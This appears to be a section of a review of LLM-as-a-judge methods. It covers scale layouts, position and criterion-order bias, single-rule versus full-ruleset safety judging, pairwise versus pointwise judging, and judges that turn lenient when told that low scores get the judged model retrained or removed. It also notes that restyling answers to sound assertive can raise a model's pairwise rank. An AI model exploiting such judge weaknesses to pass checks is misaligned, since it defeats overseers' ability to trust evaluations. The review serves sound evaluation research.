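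### Reference answers with a score attached

Li, Dou and colleagues also tried adding a reference answer with a score, such as a model answer marked 5. This changed 35% to 49% of scores, depending on the judge and benchmark. A full-mark reference generally brought the judges closer to human scores, and the researchers recommend using one. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen judges tended to give similar scores to the texts they were judging.

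The effect may come from the content of the reference answer rather than the score attached to it. The baseline prompt had no reference answer, so adding one also gave the judge new information about what a good response contains. For the lower scores, language models wrote a weaker answer to fit each level, so the content changed along with the score. A cleaner test would show the judge the same reference answer with and without its score.

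The researchers began this work after they had a similar problem while using a judge to score a financial advice assistant. Adding one example of a 4-point response shifted the scores of unrelated responses. An evaluator who adds a scored example partway through a project should therefore rescore the earlier responses before comparing them with later ones.

### Testing for a preferred position

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treat scoring against a list of levels as a multiple-choice question, in which a judge may favour options near the top or bottom of the list. Their test, balanced permutation, puts every score in every position equally often. It uses 2n orders for a scale with n levels. Half come from repeatedly moving the first level of the ascending list to the end, and half from doing the same with the descending list.

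For a three-level scale, this gives six orders. Suppose a text falls between "2 = adequate" and "3 = good", and the judge picks whichever of those two levels it reads first:

| Order of the levels | Score given | Position chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Second |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | First |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | First |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | First |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | First |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | Second |

This invented judge chooses the first position four times, the second twice and the third never. A judge that always gave the text a 2, or always a 3, would choose each position twice. The invented judge's average score is 2.5, which is sensible for a borderline text, whereas the ascending list alone gives 2 and the descending list alone gives 3.

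Xu and colleagues ran the test on six open-weight judges and four datasets. With five levels, a judge with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B favored the last position, choosing it 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time.

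To estimate how much position matters when the description also counts, the researchers fitted a model to the judges' choices:

appeal of a level = fit with the text + general liking for that score + liking for its position

The model turns these totals into probabilities, so position matters most when two levels fit about equally well. The positional part had a standard deviation of 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B. An advantage of 0.72 roughly doubles the odds of choosing a level, which can easily change the score in a borderline case but would rarely lead a judge to rate an excellent text "very poor".

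For most judges, the preference was weakest with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine. For Gemma-3-27B, nine-level results cover only two datasets. On those two, a measure of the preference's strength that runs from 0 to 1 rose by about half, from a five-level figure that works out at about 0.15 to 0.220 with nine levels. The overall five-level figure of 0.114 isn't directly comparable because it also covers datasets where the preference was weaker.

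Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. The best prompt change Xu and colleagues tried was adding two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, which reduced the spread of the positional part by about a third. This gives some indirect support to the full-mark reference that Li, Dou and colleagues recommend, and suggests that an example of a very poor answer could also help. Neither study compared one reference point with two.

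An evaluator can also average over several orders. Averaging ten balanced orders brought judges' scores closer to people's than repeating the ascending order ten times in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly with judges that had a strong preference. Ten random orders did about as well. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement and five gave 87%, so there is usually little reason to run all ten. Part of this improvement may come from finer scores, because repeated runs at temperature zero mostly return the same whole number, while averages over different orders can fall between whole numbers. The same may be true of averaging the two scale directions.

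### Whether unconventional layouts hold up

The results from Xu and colleagues are evidence against listing the levels from 5 to 1 as a general rule. This order would probably raise borderline scores with GPT-OSS-20B, which is biased towards the first position, and lower them with Gemma-3-27B, which is biased towards the last. Either order could happen to bring a particular judge's scores closer to human scores by offsetting another bias, which may be why Li, Dou and colleagues found small gains.

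A similar pattern appears when the scale's numbers change. Fujinuma kept five levels but changed the range, and the table gives the resulting rank correlations with human ratings of coherence.

| Range | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.384 | 0.452 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.309 | 0.468 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.257 | 0.313 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.426 | 0.336 |

The Qwen model did best with the conventional 1-to-5 range, while the Llama model did best with 3 to 7. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, also found that number preferences vary with the model, the task and the range. The evidence therefore supports trying an unusual layout for a particular judge, but not adopting one without a test. Both studies used only small open-weight judges, so they provide little guidance on the largest models.

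Changing the width of the scale raises the same issue. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges and twelve graduate students rate 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the judges and the students was 0.853 for 0–5, 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100, on a measure that reaches 1 only when both give the same scores, not merely the same ranking. But agreement was highest with 0–10 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, and with 0–100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, though each of these tasks had only 25 items.

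The students also used all three scales, and they agreed with one another slightly less on 0–10 than on the other two. Part of the poor result for 0–10 may therefore come from the students rather than the LLM judges. A scale of 0–5 is a reasonable starting point, but these results don't show that it is best for a given task.

### The order of the criteria

A prompt that asks for several scores at once also has to list the criteria in some order. Xu and colleagues rotated that order while keeping each criterion's scale the same. The order had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In one case, moving a criterion changed its average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

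Qwen3.5-9B's engagement scores for stories, for example, were 0.52 points above its average for that criterion when it came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. If the pass mark for engagement is fixed, the same story could pass or fail depending on where the criterion appears. Rotating the criteria and averaging the scores improved agreement with people in half of the 12 combinations tested, and random orders again did about as well as balanced ones.

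### Ranks and pass marks

An LLM judge's preference for a particular number or position doesn't necessarily change the criteria it applies. If a new layout lowers every score by one point, every text keeps its rank, but only texts that used to score at least 5 now reach a pass mark of 4.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such changes often have little effect on average rankings. In 25 of their 35 combinations, reversing the scale changed the ranking of the compared systems no more than repeating the ordinary prompt did. On BiGGen-Bench, Gemma-4-31B ranked four systems identically in both directions even though its deficit on individual scores was 12.3 percentage points. But gpt-4o-mini's two rankings of those systems correlated at only 0.286.

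Asato and colleagues found a similar difference between scores and ranks when they tried to correct judges' preferences for certain numbers. They gave the judge the task instructions but asked it for a random number, then used any departure from equal probabilities to adjust its real scores. For the coherence of summaries, this cut the average squared error across five judges from 2.15 to 1.02, but raised the average rank correlation with human ratings only from 0.344 to 0.380. Results on other tasks were mixed, and the method needs access to the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial services do not fully provide.

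Rankings of individual answers are less stable than rankings of systems. Xu and colleagues compared four answers to each prompt and found that the top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts when they averaged scores over balanced orders instead of using the ascending order. This probably overstates how often the judge's preference reversed, because whole-number scores often tie and averaging over several orders can break the tie. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no preference for any position, changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts.

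A layout can also change how much a criterion affects the total score. Suppose answer A scores 5 for coherence and 3 for consistency, while answer B scores 2 and 5. A wins by 8 points to 7. If a new layout pushes coherence scores towards the middle, so that A gets 4 and B gets 3, B wins by 8 to 7. The judge may still interpret coherence in the same way, but coherence now makes less difference to the total. The SummEval deficits suggest this could happen, because reversal usually affected coherence more than consistency.

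To check for this, an evaluator can compare the spread of scores on each criterion under two layouts, or fit the criterion weights separately for each layout. For a gate, it is more useful to count the texts that cross the pass mark when the layout changes and compare that count with the number that cross it between identical runs. The evaluator should then choose the pass mark using human-labeled texts scored under the final layout, and choose it again if the layout changes.

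## Choosing how much to judge at once

The order of the criteria can affect a judge only if it scores several of them in one call. An evaluator could avoid the problem by sending each criterion separately, but this takes more calls. The evaluator can also have the judge score one answer alone or compare two. Both choices change what the judge reads alongside a criterion, even when the criterion's wording stays the same. This can affect how strictly the judge applies the criterion or how much weight the criterion gets.

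### One rule or all of them

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested the first choice with rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The researchers reduced it to 57 one-line rules, such as "Be warm", "Do not lie" and "Don't provide information hazards". Six judges assessed 500 scenarios, typically a user's message and an AI's reply, and answered yes, no or unsure to whether the reply broke the rules.

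The researchers gave each judge the rules in two ways. In the separate calls, the judge received one rule at a time. In the full-ruleset call, it received all 57 and gave one verdict on the whole set. The researchers made every call five times to allow for randomness.

In one scenario, a tired parent wants a plain answer on whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old who won't sleep. The reply calls it generally safe for short-term use, gives a dose and suggests trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, it found a violation, because a specific dose for a child amounts to medical advice. When it was given all 57 rules, it found no violations in the same reply.

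To count such cases, Liao and colleagues score yes as 1, unsure as ½ and no as 0. A judge is inconsistent on a scenario if

full-ruleset verdict ≠ highest of the separate verdicts

The formula assumes that a reply breaks the ruleset if it breaks any one rule. For example, if 56 separate verdicts are 0 and one is 1, the full-ruleset verdict should be 1. If the highest separate verdict is ½, the judge should be unsure whether the reply breaks the ruleset.

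The researchers also compared how often a judge found a violation of each rule when it saw the rule alone and when it saw the full ruleset. In the version of the full-ruleset call used for this comparison, the judge had to write down a verdict on every rule before giving its overall verdict. Depending on the judge, the two rates differed significantly for 37 to 45 of the 57 rules (64.9% to 78.9%). A rule's violation rate can differ significantly even if most of its individual verdicts stay the same.

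Nearly all the shifts were towards leniency. Many of the largest were on style rules, including "Be concise and conversational", "Be creative" and "Be warm", where a missed violation does little harm. But all six judges were also less likely to find a violation of the rule against pursuing objectives the model wasn't given. Four rules became stricter in the full set for at least one judge. One was the rule about preventing imminent real-world harm, which the researchers also list among the rules that became more lenient, so the judges apparently differed on it.

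Some of the most serious rules remain untested. For instance, the scenarios contain almost no replies that break the rule against sexual content involving minors, so the lack of a significant shift on that rule means very little.

The full-ruleset call and the single-rule calls disagree because the judge gives different verdicts on individual rules when it sees all the rules together. In the full-ruleset call, the overall verdict almost always matched the list of verdicts in the same response, so mistakes in combining verdicts explain little of the disagreement.

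### False alarms add up

Liao and colleagues also drew random subsets of the rules, from two rules up to all 57. Inconsistency affected roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules and 40–80% with all 57.

Some of this growth would happen even if the surrounding rules had no effect on the judge. If a text breaks none of K rules, but each check has a small, independent chance f of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ.

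| Number of rules | At least one false alarm, f = 1% | At least one false alarm, f = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 6% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 57 | 44% | 82% |

If the full-ruleset call correctly finds no violations, all of these texts count as inconsistent. A judge could therefore have a 44% inconsistency rate while applying each rule correctly 99% of the time.

The researchers addressed part of this objection by recomputing inconsistency from the median of the five repeats and comparing it with a baseline from repeated draws, which was low for all six judges. That is good evidence against random false alarms, but it doesn't rule out false alarms that a judge repeats every time. For example, a judge might always decide that a plain explanation of tax forms breaks "Be creative", and one such verdict among 57 is enough to raise the maximum to 1.

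Comparing each rule's violation rate alone with its rate in the full set gives stronger evidence, because it doesn't involve taking a maximum across rules. If a rule has a 1% false-alarm rate alone and none in the full set, its violation rate falls by at most one percentage point, however many other rules there are. The larger drops must mean that the judge treats the rule itself differently.

The judge may reason less about each rule when it has 57 to check. In another scenario, a passenger who feels "a bit buzzed" asks whether to take over driving from someone drunker, and the reply says yes. GPT-OSS-120B found a violation when it was given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, after reasoning at length about whether the passenger might also be over the legal limit. With all 57 rules in the prompt, it dismissed the same rule in two short sentences, saying that the reply encouraged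 safe behaviour.

Brief reasoning can't explain every case, though. Gemma-4-31B assessed a reply on how to build an anonymous lending app while avoiding financial regulation. When it judged all the rules in one call, it identified the rule on illicit behaviour as the tricky one and discussed it in detail, but still reached the opposite verdict from the one it gave when judging that rule separately.

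The separate call may also make a judge too strict. A judge given a single rule may infer that the rule is relevant to the text, since there would otherwise be little reason to ask. Muse-Glimmer-30B seems to have made this inference when judging whether a reply about light signals to aircraft broke the rule on complying with the law. While leaning towards yes, its reasoning noted that the ruleset contained only that rule. A single trace is weak evidence, but an evaluator can test the idea by adding a few obviously irrelevant rules to the separate call and counting how many reported violations disappear.

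### Which verdict is right

These scenarios have no human labels, so the study can't show whether the separate verdicts are too strict or the full-ruleset verdicts too lenient. The published cases don't settle it either. The melatonin verdict looks more reasonable when the judge sees the rule alone. But GPT-OSS-120B also found an information hazard in a reply that described how to track a plane with a telescope but repeatedly told a student not to aim a laser at aircraft, and reasonable people could disagree about that verdict.

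Rules often need to be read together to be understood correctly. Liao and colleagues cite the whole-text canon, a principle of legal interpretation that requires reading a text as a whole. In their own ruleset, "No topic is off limits" seems, taken alone, to forbid a refusal to explain how to prepare a poison, but the refusal looks right when the rule is read with "Don't provide information hazards". A judge that sees only the first rule cannot know about the exception.

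Such conflicts may be more common with the one-line rules than with the full Model Spec, which explains its rules in more detail. Liao and colleagues instead expect judges that struggle with short rules to do worse with long ones, but they have tested neither possibility.

The researchers also tested whether ranking the rules helps. The original Model Spec has five levels of authority, and its 20 "root" rules override everything else. When the researchers added the levels to the prompt and gave the separate calls the higher-ranking rules as context, inconsistency fell significantly for three judges, rose for two and did not change significantly for one. Every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of scenarios under a more forgiving measure that ignores missed violations of rules below the root level. A lower-ranking rule can't excuse violations of root rules, although one root rule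 might still qualify another.

The written reasoning suggests that a rule's author could make the two calls less likely to differ by stating whether disclaimers count. In the cases about anonymous lending, historical poisons and multi-day fasting, the full-ruleset verdict relied on the reply's warnings and disclaimers, while the separate verdict treated the same warnings as insufficient. None of the rules mentions disclaimers, so each judge had to decide whether they count. A rule could say "even if the reply includes a disclaimer" or "unless the reply includes a disclaimer".

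### Prompts, training and rewritten rules

Liao and colleagues tried to reduce the inconsistency in three ways. The simplest was to change the prompt. A naive prompt asked only whether the reply broke the ruleset. Given this prompt, Gemma-4-31B usually checked the rules that seemed most likely to have been broken, while Olmo-3-32B mostly listed every rule but sometimes focused on one and neglected the rest. A second prompt encouraged the judge to go through the rules one by one, and a third forced it to do so by requiring a list of 57 verdicts.

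Requiring a complete list reduced inconsistency for Olmo-3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna but increased it for Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5, so evaluators need to test the effect on the judge they use. Even when it doesn't improve consistency, a complete list is useful because it shows which rules the judge marked as broken.

Training Gemma-4-31B with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning, worked better. The main reward was the probability that the model's full-ruleset verdict matched the highest verdict the original model gave when judging each rule separately. On scenarios held back from training, inconsistency fell from 0.709 to 0.375. Training changed 36.4% of the full-ruleset verdicts but only 3.7% of the verdicts on individual rules. The model still used all three answers, so it had not learned a trick such as always finding a violation.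 It also reasoned for longer, using about 2,200 tokens per ruleset instead of 1,600.

The researchers trained the judge's full-ruleset verdicts to match its separate ones, but they say the reverse would be equally valid. If the separate calls raise too many false alarms, the trained judge has learned to reproduce them. Before choosing a direction, a developer would need human verdicts on a sample of the scenarios where the two methods disagree.

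The third approach rewrites the rules and leaves the judge unchanged. RuleForge, an automated system, alternates between searching for scenarios on which the current rules are ambiguous and revising the rules to remove the ambiguity. To measure ambiguity, Gemma-4-31B judges each scenario under twelve interpretive strategies, and the system computes the spread of the verdicts. A penalty discourages revisions that depart from the original intent.

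The researchers ran RuleForge ten times and kept the two rulesets with the highest training reward. On 500 new scenarios, 17.8% of cases became consistent under one ruleset and 21.4% under the other, while about 4% became inconsistent. Both rulesets had gained rules that set priorities among the other rules and created exemptions from them.

That fits the idea that much of the problem lies in conflicts the original rules leave open. But an exemption can also make a judge more consistent simply by reducing the number of cases that could count as violations, and deleting "Be creative" altogether would probably do the same. The researchers say that people should check every revised ruleset, and the most important thing to check is whether whoever wrote the rules would have accepted each exemption.

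Few evaluators could afford to repeat the full measurement, which takes 142,500 separate calls per judge for 57 rules, 500 scenarios and five repeats. A smaller version is still useful. An evaluator can run both kinds of call on 50 or 100 texts, find the rules whose violation rates differ most, and ask people to decide the disputed cases without telling them which call produced which verdict. If people mostly agree with the separate calls on a safety rule, that rule should get its own call, even if the rest of the ruleset stays together.

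### The same choice with shorter rubrics

Most rubrics have far fewer than 57 criteria, and some come with human scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared the two modes on rubrics of this kind. Three inexpensive judges assessed 1,021 texts and dialogues from seven benchmarks, with an average of about five criteria per text. Each judge assessed them twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with a single call for the whole rubric that still required a verdict on each criterion.

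| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that differ between the two modes | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that change when the whole-rubric call is repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Change beyond the repeat baseline, in points | 9.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| Approximate cost, one criterion per call | $1.80 | $20 | $4.20 |
| Approximate cost, whole rubric per call | $1.00 | $11 | $3.40 |

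The second and third rows cover only the tenth of the texts that the judges assessed again, so the third row isn't exactly the difference between the first two. All three differences in the third row are statistically significant. The two modes ran eight days apart under model names that don't fix a version, so a model update could have caused some of the change.

The changed verdicts had little effect on accuracy. The researchers compared the modes for three judges on nine sets of texts, making 27 comparisons. Accuracy differed significantly in four. The whole-rubric mode was more accurate in two of these and less accurate in the other two, but only the two gains remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In 16 other comparisons, the modes were within five percentage points of each other, and the remaining seven were too uncertain to classify.

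Both gains were on essays by learners of English, where Luna's accuracy rose by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. Luna scored the essays an average of 1.28 levels below the human raters with one criterion per call, and 1.05 levels below with the whole rubric. Gemini's shortfall also shrank, from 0.77 levels to 0.67, although DeepSeek's grew slightly. Giving Luna and Gemini all the criteria together raised their scores, much as it made judges more lenient about OpenAI's rules. Here the higher scores were closer to the human ones, so greater leniency with a longer prompt is not necessarily an error.

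An average can also hide opposite changes on different criteria. Switching from separate calls to the whole rubric raised the share of essays on which Luna matched the human score from 13.2% to 30.6% for syntax, but lowered it from 44.6% to 32.6% for cohesion. An evaluator who cares about one criterion should compare the two modes on that criterion.

Using a separate call for each criterion took about five times as many requests, but it cost less than twice as much for Luna and Gemini, and only about a fifth more for DeepSeek. Presumably much of the cost comes from the judge's reasoning about each criterion, which is needed whether the criteria are judged separately or together. The difference would probably be greater for long texts with short verdicts, since the judge would have to reread the whole text for each criterion.

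Other evidence favours separate calls. Liao and colleagues cite *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark of judges that check whether answers follow instructions, in which judges gave better verdicts separately than together. Separate calls also seem to reduce the halo effect. They are a sensible default for criteria that can be understood alone, such as "names the correct dose". Criteria that qualify one another belong in the same call unless each one includes its exceptions.

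### Why a second answer changes the task

In a pairwise comparison, the judge also sees a rival answer. Research on human judgment gives two reasons why this might change how much each attribute counts.

Some attributes are hard to assess without a comparison. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked people how much they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among people who saw only one, those shown the new-looking dictionary offered more. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect.

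The kind of response people are asked to give can also change how they weigh attributes. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) compared choosing between two options with matching, in which people fill in a missing value to make the options equally attractive. The more important attribute had more influence when people chose than when they matched. Both tasks involved two options, so having a second option to compare can't explain the difference.

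It is unclear how far either effect carries over to language models. Seeing a second answer may help a model less than it would help a person, because training on many answers may already have given the model a standard for typical thoroughness. The two effects can also conflict. If accuracy is the most important attribute but thoroughness is the hardest to judge alone, Hsee's account suggests that a comparison should give thoroughness more influence, while contingent weighting suggests that a choice should favour accuracy.

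An LLM judge's verdicts could also differ between pointwise and pairwise judging without any change in its weights. Suppose answers A and B are equally accurate and complete, but B sounds slightly more confident, and the judge gives confidence a tiny weight. If A's weighted score is 4.20 and B's is 4.25, both round to 4 in pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the judge has to pick the better answer, so B wins. A small preference can therefore decide a pairwise verdict, even if it is for something the rubric never mentions.

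### When an irrelevant difference decides

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how much irrelevant features affect judgments under each protocol. Their four judges were small and large models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which are now old. In one experiment, the judges had to assess only whether a response followed three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Software could check this, so the researchers knew that both responses in a pair followed every instruction. They had rewritten one of the two to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering.

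The correct verdict was always a tie, and the pairwise prompt offered that option.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score in pointwise judging | 84.6% | 93.2% | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| Tie in pairwise judging | 2.4% | 3.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% |

Allowing ties is evidently not enough to make a judge use them. Rounding probably affected the pointwise figures. Tripathi and colleagues describe scores weighted by the model's probabilities. Such scores would rarely be identical, so the researchers presumably rounded them before counting ties.

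A judge that gave every response the same score would get a perfect result on this test, so a second experiment was needed to show that the pointwise scores still depended on quality. The researchers paired a response that followed all the instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them, and made the faulty response more assertive. The two large judges' pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when the faulty response broke only one or two instructions, but their pointwise accuracy hardly changed. This is the study's most convincing result, because it shows that the pointwise judges could still tell good responses from bad ones.

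The main figures come from MT-Bench, where the judge first compared two existing answers to a question. The researchers then rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles and asked the judge again. Its preference flipped in about 35% of cases in pairwise judging and about 9% in pointwise judging, and these rates were almost the same for all three styles.

These numbers are harder to interpret. The study had no control in which the rewriting model paraphrased the answer without adding a style, so part of the 35% may come from the rewriting itself. The style may also have been relevant in some cases, because the instructions for the long-winded version called for expert-level language, which might reasonably count in an answer's favor on some questions. And the study has no correct answers for MT-Bench, so a flipped verdict is not necessarily a mistake.

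The flips were large enough to affect a ranking. When the researchers rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models to sound more assertive, those models rose considerably under pairwise judging and much less under pointwise judging. A developer could raise a model's rank under pairwise judging by making its answers sound more assertive.

### Winners with nearly equal scores

*The Coin Flip Judge?* tested the same judges with both protocols on answers of similar quality. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two answers to each of 29 questions fifty times and also scored each answer alone fifty times on a scale from 1 to 10.

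The study defines a question's flip rate as the share of comparisons that disagreed with the most common verdict. If 43 of 50 comparisons favour A and 7 favour B, the flip rate is 14%. The average was 13.6%, but questions varied widely. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while about a quarter of the questions exceeded 20%. For a question with a flip rate of 14%, two random runs disagree 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86), because they disagree whenever exactly one of them gives the minority verdict. This is higher than the study's suggestion that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun.

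These flips partly reflect the order of the answers, which the study shuffled between runs. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate near 50% even with no randomness of its own. GPT-4o-mini did favour the first position, which won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions. To separate position bias from randomness, an evaluator has to repeat each order several times and compare the runs within each order.

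The average pointwise scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. The study concludes that the judges often pick a winner with little evidence that it is better. That may be true, and it fits the rarity of ties in the formatting experiment. But the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left the pointwise scores little room to differ. A judge could have a sound reason to prefer one of two excellent answers and still give both a 9.

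The study's significance test doesn't resolve this, because it measures whether one set of answers scored higher overall. If A is clearly better on half the questions and B on the other half, the differences cancel out and the test detects neither. Testing each question separately would be more informative, as would using a rubric hard enough that good answers score around 6.

### When the rival changes the criteria

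Another weakness of pairwise judging is that the criteria can depend on which answers are being compared. In this invented example, three answers have the same total score but different strengths.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Answer B | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Answer C | 3 | 1 | 5 |

If the judge decides each comparison on the attribute where the two answers differ most, A might beat B on accuracy, B beat C on clarity, and C beat A on brevity. Each verdict has a plausible justification, but together they form a cycle, so no ranking of the three answers fits them all. A judge that gave each attribute a fixed weight would produce such a cycle only by chance. In this example, an attribute's weight depends on which two answers are being compared, so every attribute is a conditional criterion.

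Tripathi and colleagues tested LLM judges for circular preferences of this kind on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of model responses. The preferences were circular in 10.8% of samples with Llama 3 8B as the judge and in 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter version. They also had the judges rank three answers at once, then replaced one and checked whether the order of the other two reversed. The order reversed in 7.1% to 10.5% of cases when the replaced answer came last in the prompt, and in 13.5% to 17.0% when it came first.

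The study doesn't report how often verdicts change when either test is repeated unchanged, so some of the reversals are probably noise. It also can't show which attributes gained or lost weight. An evaluator could find out by fitting separate weights to the same judge's verdicts under each protocol, or for close and distant rivals.

Pointwise judging gives each answer its own number, so it can't produce circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also needs fewer calls to rank many answers. Ten answers take ten pointwise calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 90. A pairwise comparison can't show whether an output is safe to release, because both outputs may be unacceptable.

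Comparisons are still useful when the answers are so similar that they would all get the same score. Before relying on comparisons, an evaluator can test the judge on pairs that are equal on every stated criterion and differ only in tone or length, with a neutral paraphrase as a control. If the judge picks the more assertive answer in most of these pairs, its verdicts on similar answers mainly reflect tone, and tied pointwise scores would be more accurate.

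## Controlling what else the judge is told

Besides material that is part of the judge's task, such as a rival answer or a long list of rules, many judge prompts include information that no criterion uses. A team may explain what the evaluation is for and what will happen to models that fail it. When a model revises a text until it passes, the software running the loop may tell the judge the previous draft's score. A judge that checks an AI agent's work may get a note from a human reviewer, or a label from a cheaper model that screened the work first.

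### Testing one added sentence

An evaluator can test whether such information matters by giving the judge identical texts with and without it. A third version should replace the information with a neutral sentence of about the same length, because adding any sentence can change verdicts. For example, "Files with long names will be shortened" could replace "Models with low scores will be retrained". The evaluator should run each version at least twice.

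In this invented example, a judge labels 300 borderline texts as safe or unsafe.

| Added sentence | Judged unsafe, first run | Judged unsafe, second run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 32% |
| Neutral | 27% | 28% |
| Consequence | 24% | 25% |

Without the middle row, the consequence seems to lower the rate by 8 percentage points. The middle row shows that 5 of those points come from adding a sentence at all, and only 3 from what the sentence means. A single neutral sentence may have its own effect, so it is safer to try two or three. Another check is to reverse the consequence ("Models with high scores will be retrained"). If the reversed sentence has the same effect as the original, the judge is probably not responding to which scores bring the consequence.

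### Telling the judge what happens to the model

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when told that a verdict has consequences for the model being judged. The study used 1,520 responses to questions from MT-Bench and two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard. The responses included good answers, subtly flawed or harmful ones, refusals and plainly harmful answers. Three open-weight judges labelled every response under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments.

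In the baseline condition, the system prompt said only that the judge was a helpful AI assistant. The other three added that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low safety scores would be permanently removed, or that models with high safety scores would be deployed to millions of users.

DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, shifted the most on the two safety benchmarks. When the prompt mentioned deployment, it judged 23.3% of HarmBench's borderline responses unsafe, down from 33.1%. The researchers had expected the mention of deployment to make judges stricter, since a mistake could reach millions of people. They suggest that training has taught these models to avoid conflict whenever the stakes are high.

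The experiment can't distinguish that explanation from a simpler one, because it had no control condition that added neutral sentences. Each of the three conditions added two sentences under the heading "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", and any passage of that length and emphasis might have made the judges more lenient. Threats and a reward mostly shifted verdicts in the same direction, which fits the simpler explanation at least as well.

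Each judge also assessed each response only once per condition, so there is no baseline for how much verdicts vary between identical runs. DeepSeek-R1 ran at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some randomness in its verdicts. Random flips affect a net change less than a count of flips, because they largely cancel out. But the 9.8-point fall is the most extreme of 72 results, so it probably overstates the true effect. On WildGuard, the same judge's rate of unsafe verdicts on borderline responses rose from 34.9% to 37.2% under the same condition.

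The 72 results cover every combination of three judges, two safety benchmarks, four kinds of response and three added passages. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of them show leniency, and that a count this high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Their detailed tables contain 46 falls, 10 cases of no change and 16 rises, so even counting "no change" as lenient gives 56, not 58.

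The calculation also treats the 72 results as independent, although each baseline figure is used in three of them. For example, DeepSeek-V3 labeled one of 150 HarmBench refusals unsafe in the baseline condition and none in the other three conditions, so that one verdict accounts for three of the lenient results.

A fairer count combines the results that share a baseline. This leaves 24 groups, of which 17 fell on average, 5 rose and 2 stayed the same. If rises and falls were equally likely, 17 or more of the 22 groups that changed would fall a little less than 1% of the time. The groups still aren't fully independent, since all three judges read the same responses, but the added passages probably made the judges somewhat more lenient.

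However, the effect is smaller than the summary suggests. The paper gives average shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 percentage points for the nine combinations of judge and condition, but averaging the figures in its detailed tables gives −0.3 to −2.6. No independent replication seems to have appeared, so the study justifies testing a judge for this effect but doesn't reliably show how large it is.

### A change of threshold or of criterion

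The HarmBench results mostly fit the idea that a more lenient judge has a higher threshold for calling a response unsafe. The shifts were largest on borderline responses, many of which lie close to any threshold.

The MT-Bench results, which are not included in the count of 72, do not fit this pattern. The table shows the share of unsafe verdicts from the two judges with nearly complete results on that benchmark.

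| Judge and kind of response | Baseline | Retraining | Removal | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, flawed answers | 73.8% | 66.3% | 67.5% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, refusals | 55.0% | 63.8% | 66.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, flawed answers | 65.4% | 57.7% | 61.0% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, refusals | 77.2% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 77.3% |

With the added passages, both judges became more lenient towards flawed answers and, in most cases, stricter towards refusals. Moving a single threshold can't produce both changes, because a higher threshold can only reduce the number of unsafe verdicts. Each percentage is based on about 80 responses, so the largest changes involve only around ten verdicts, but the direction is consistent.

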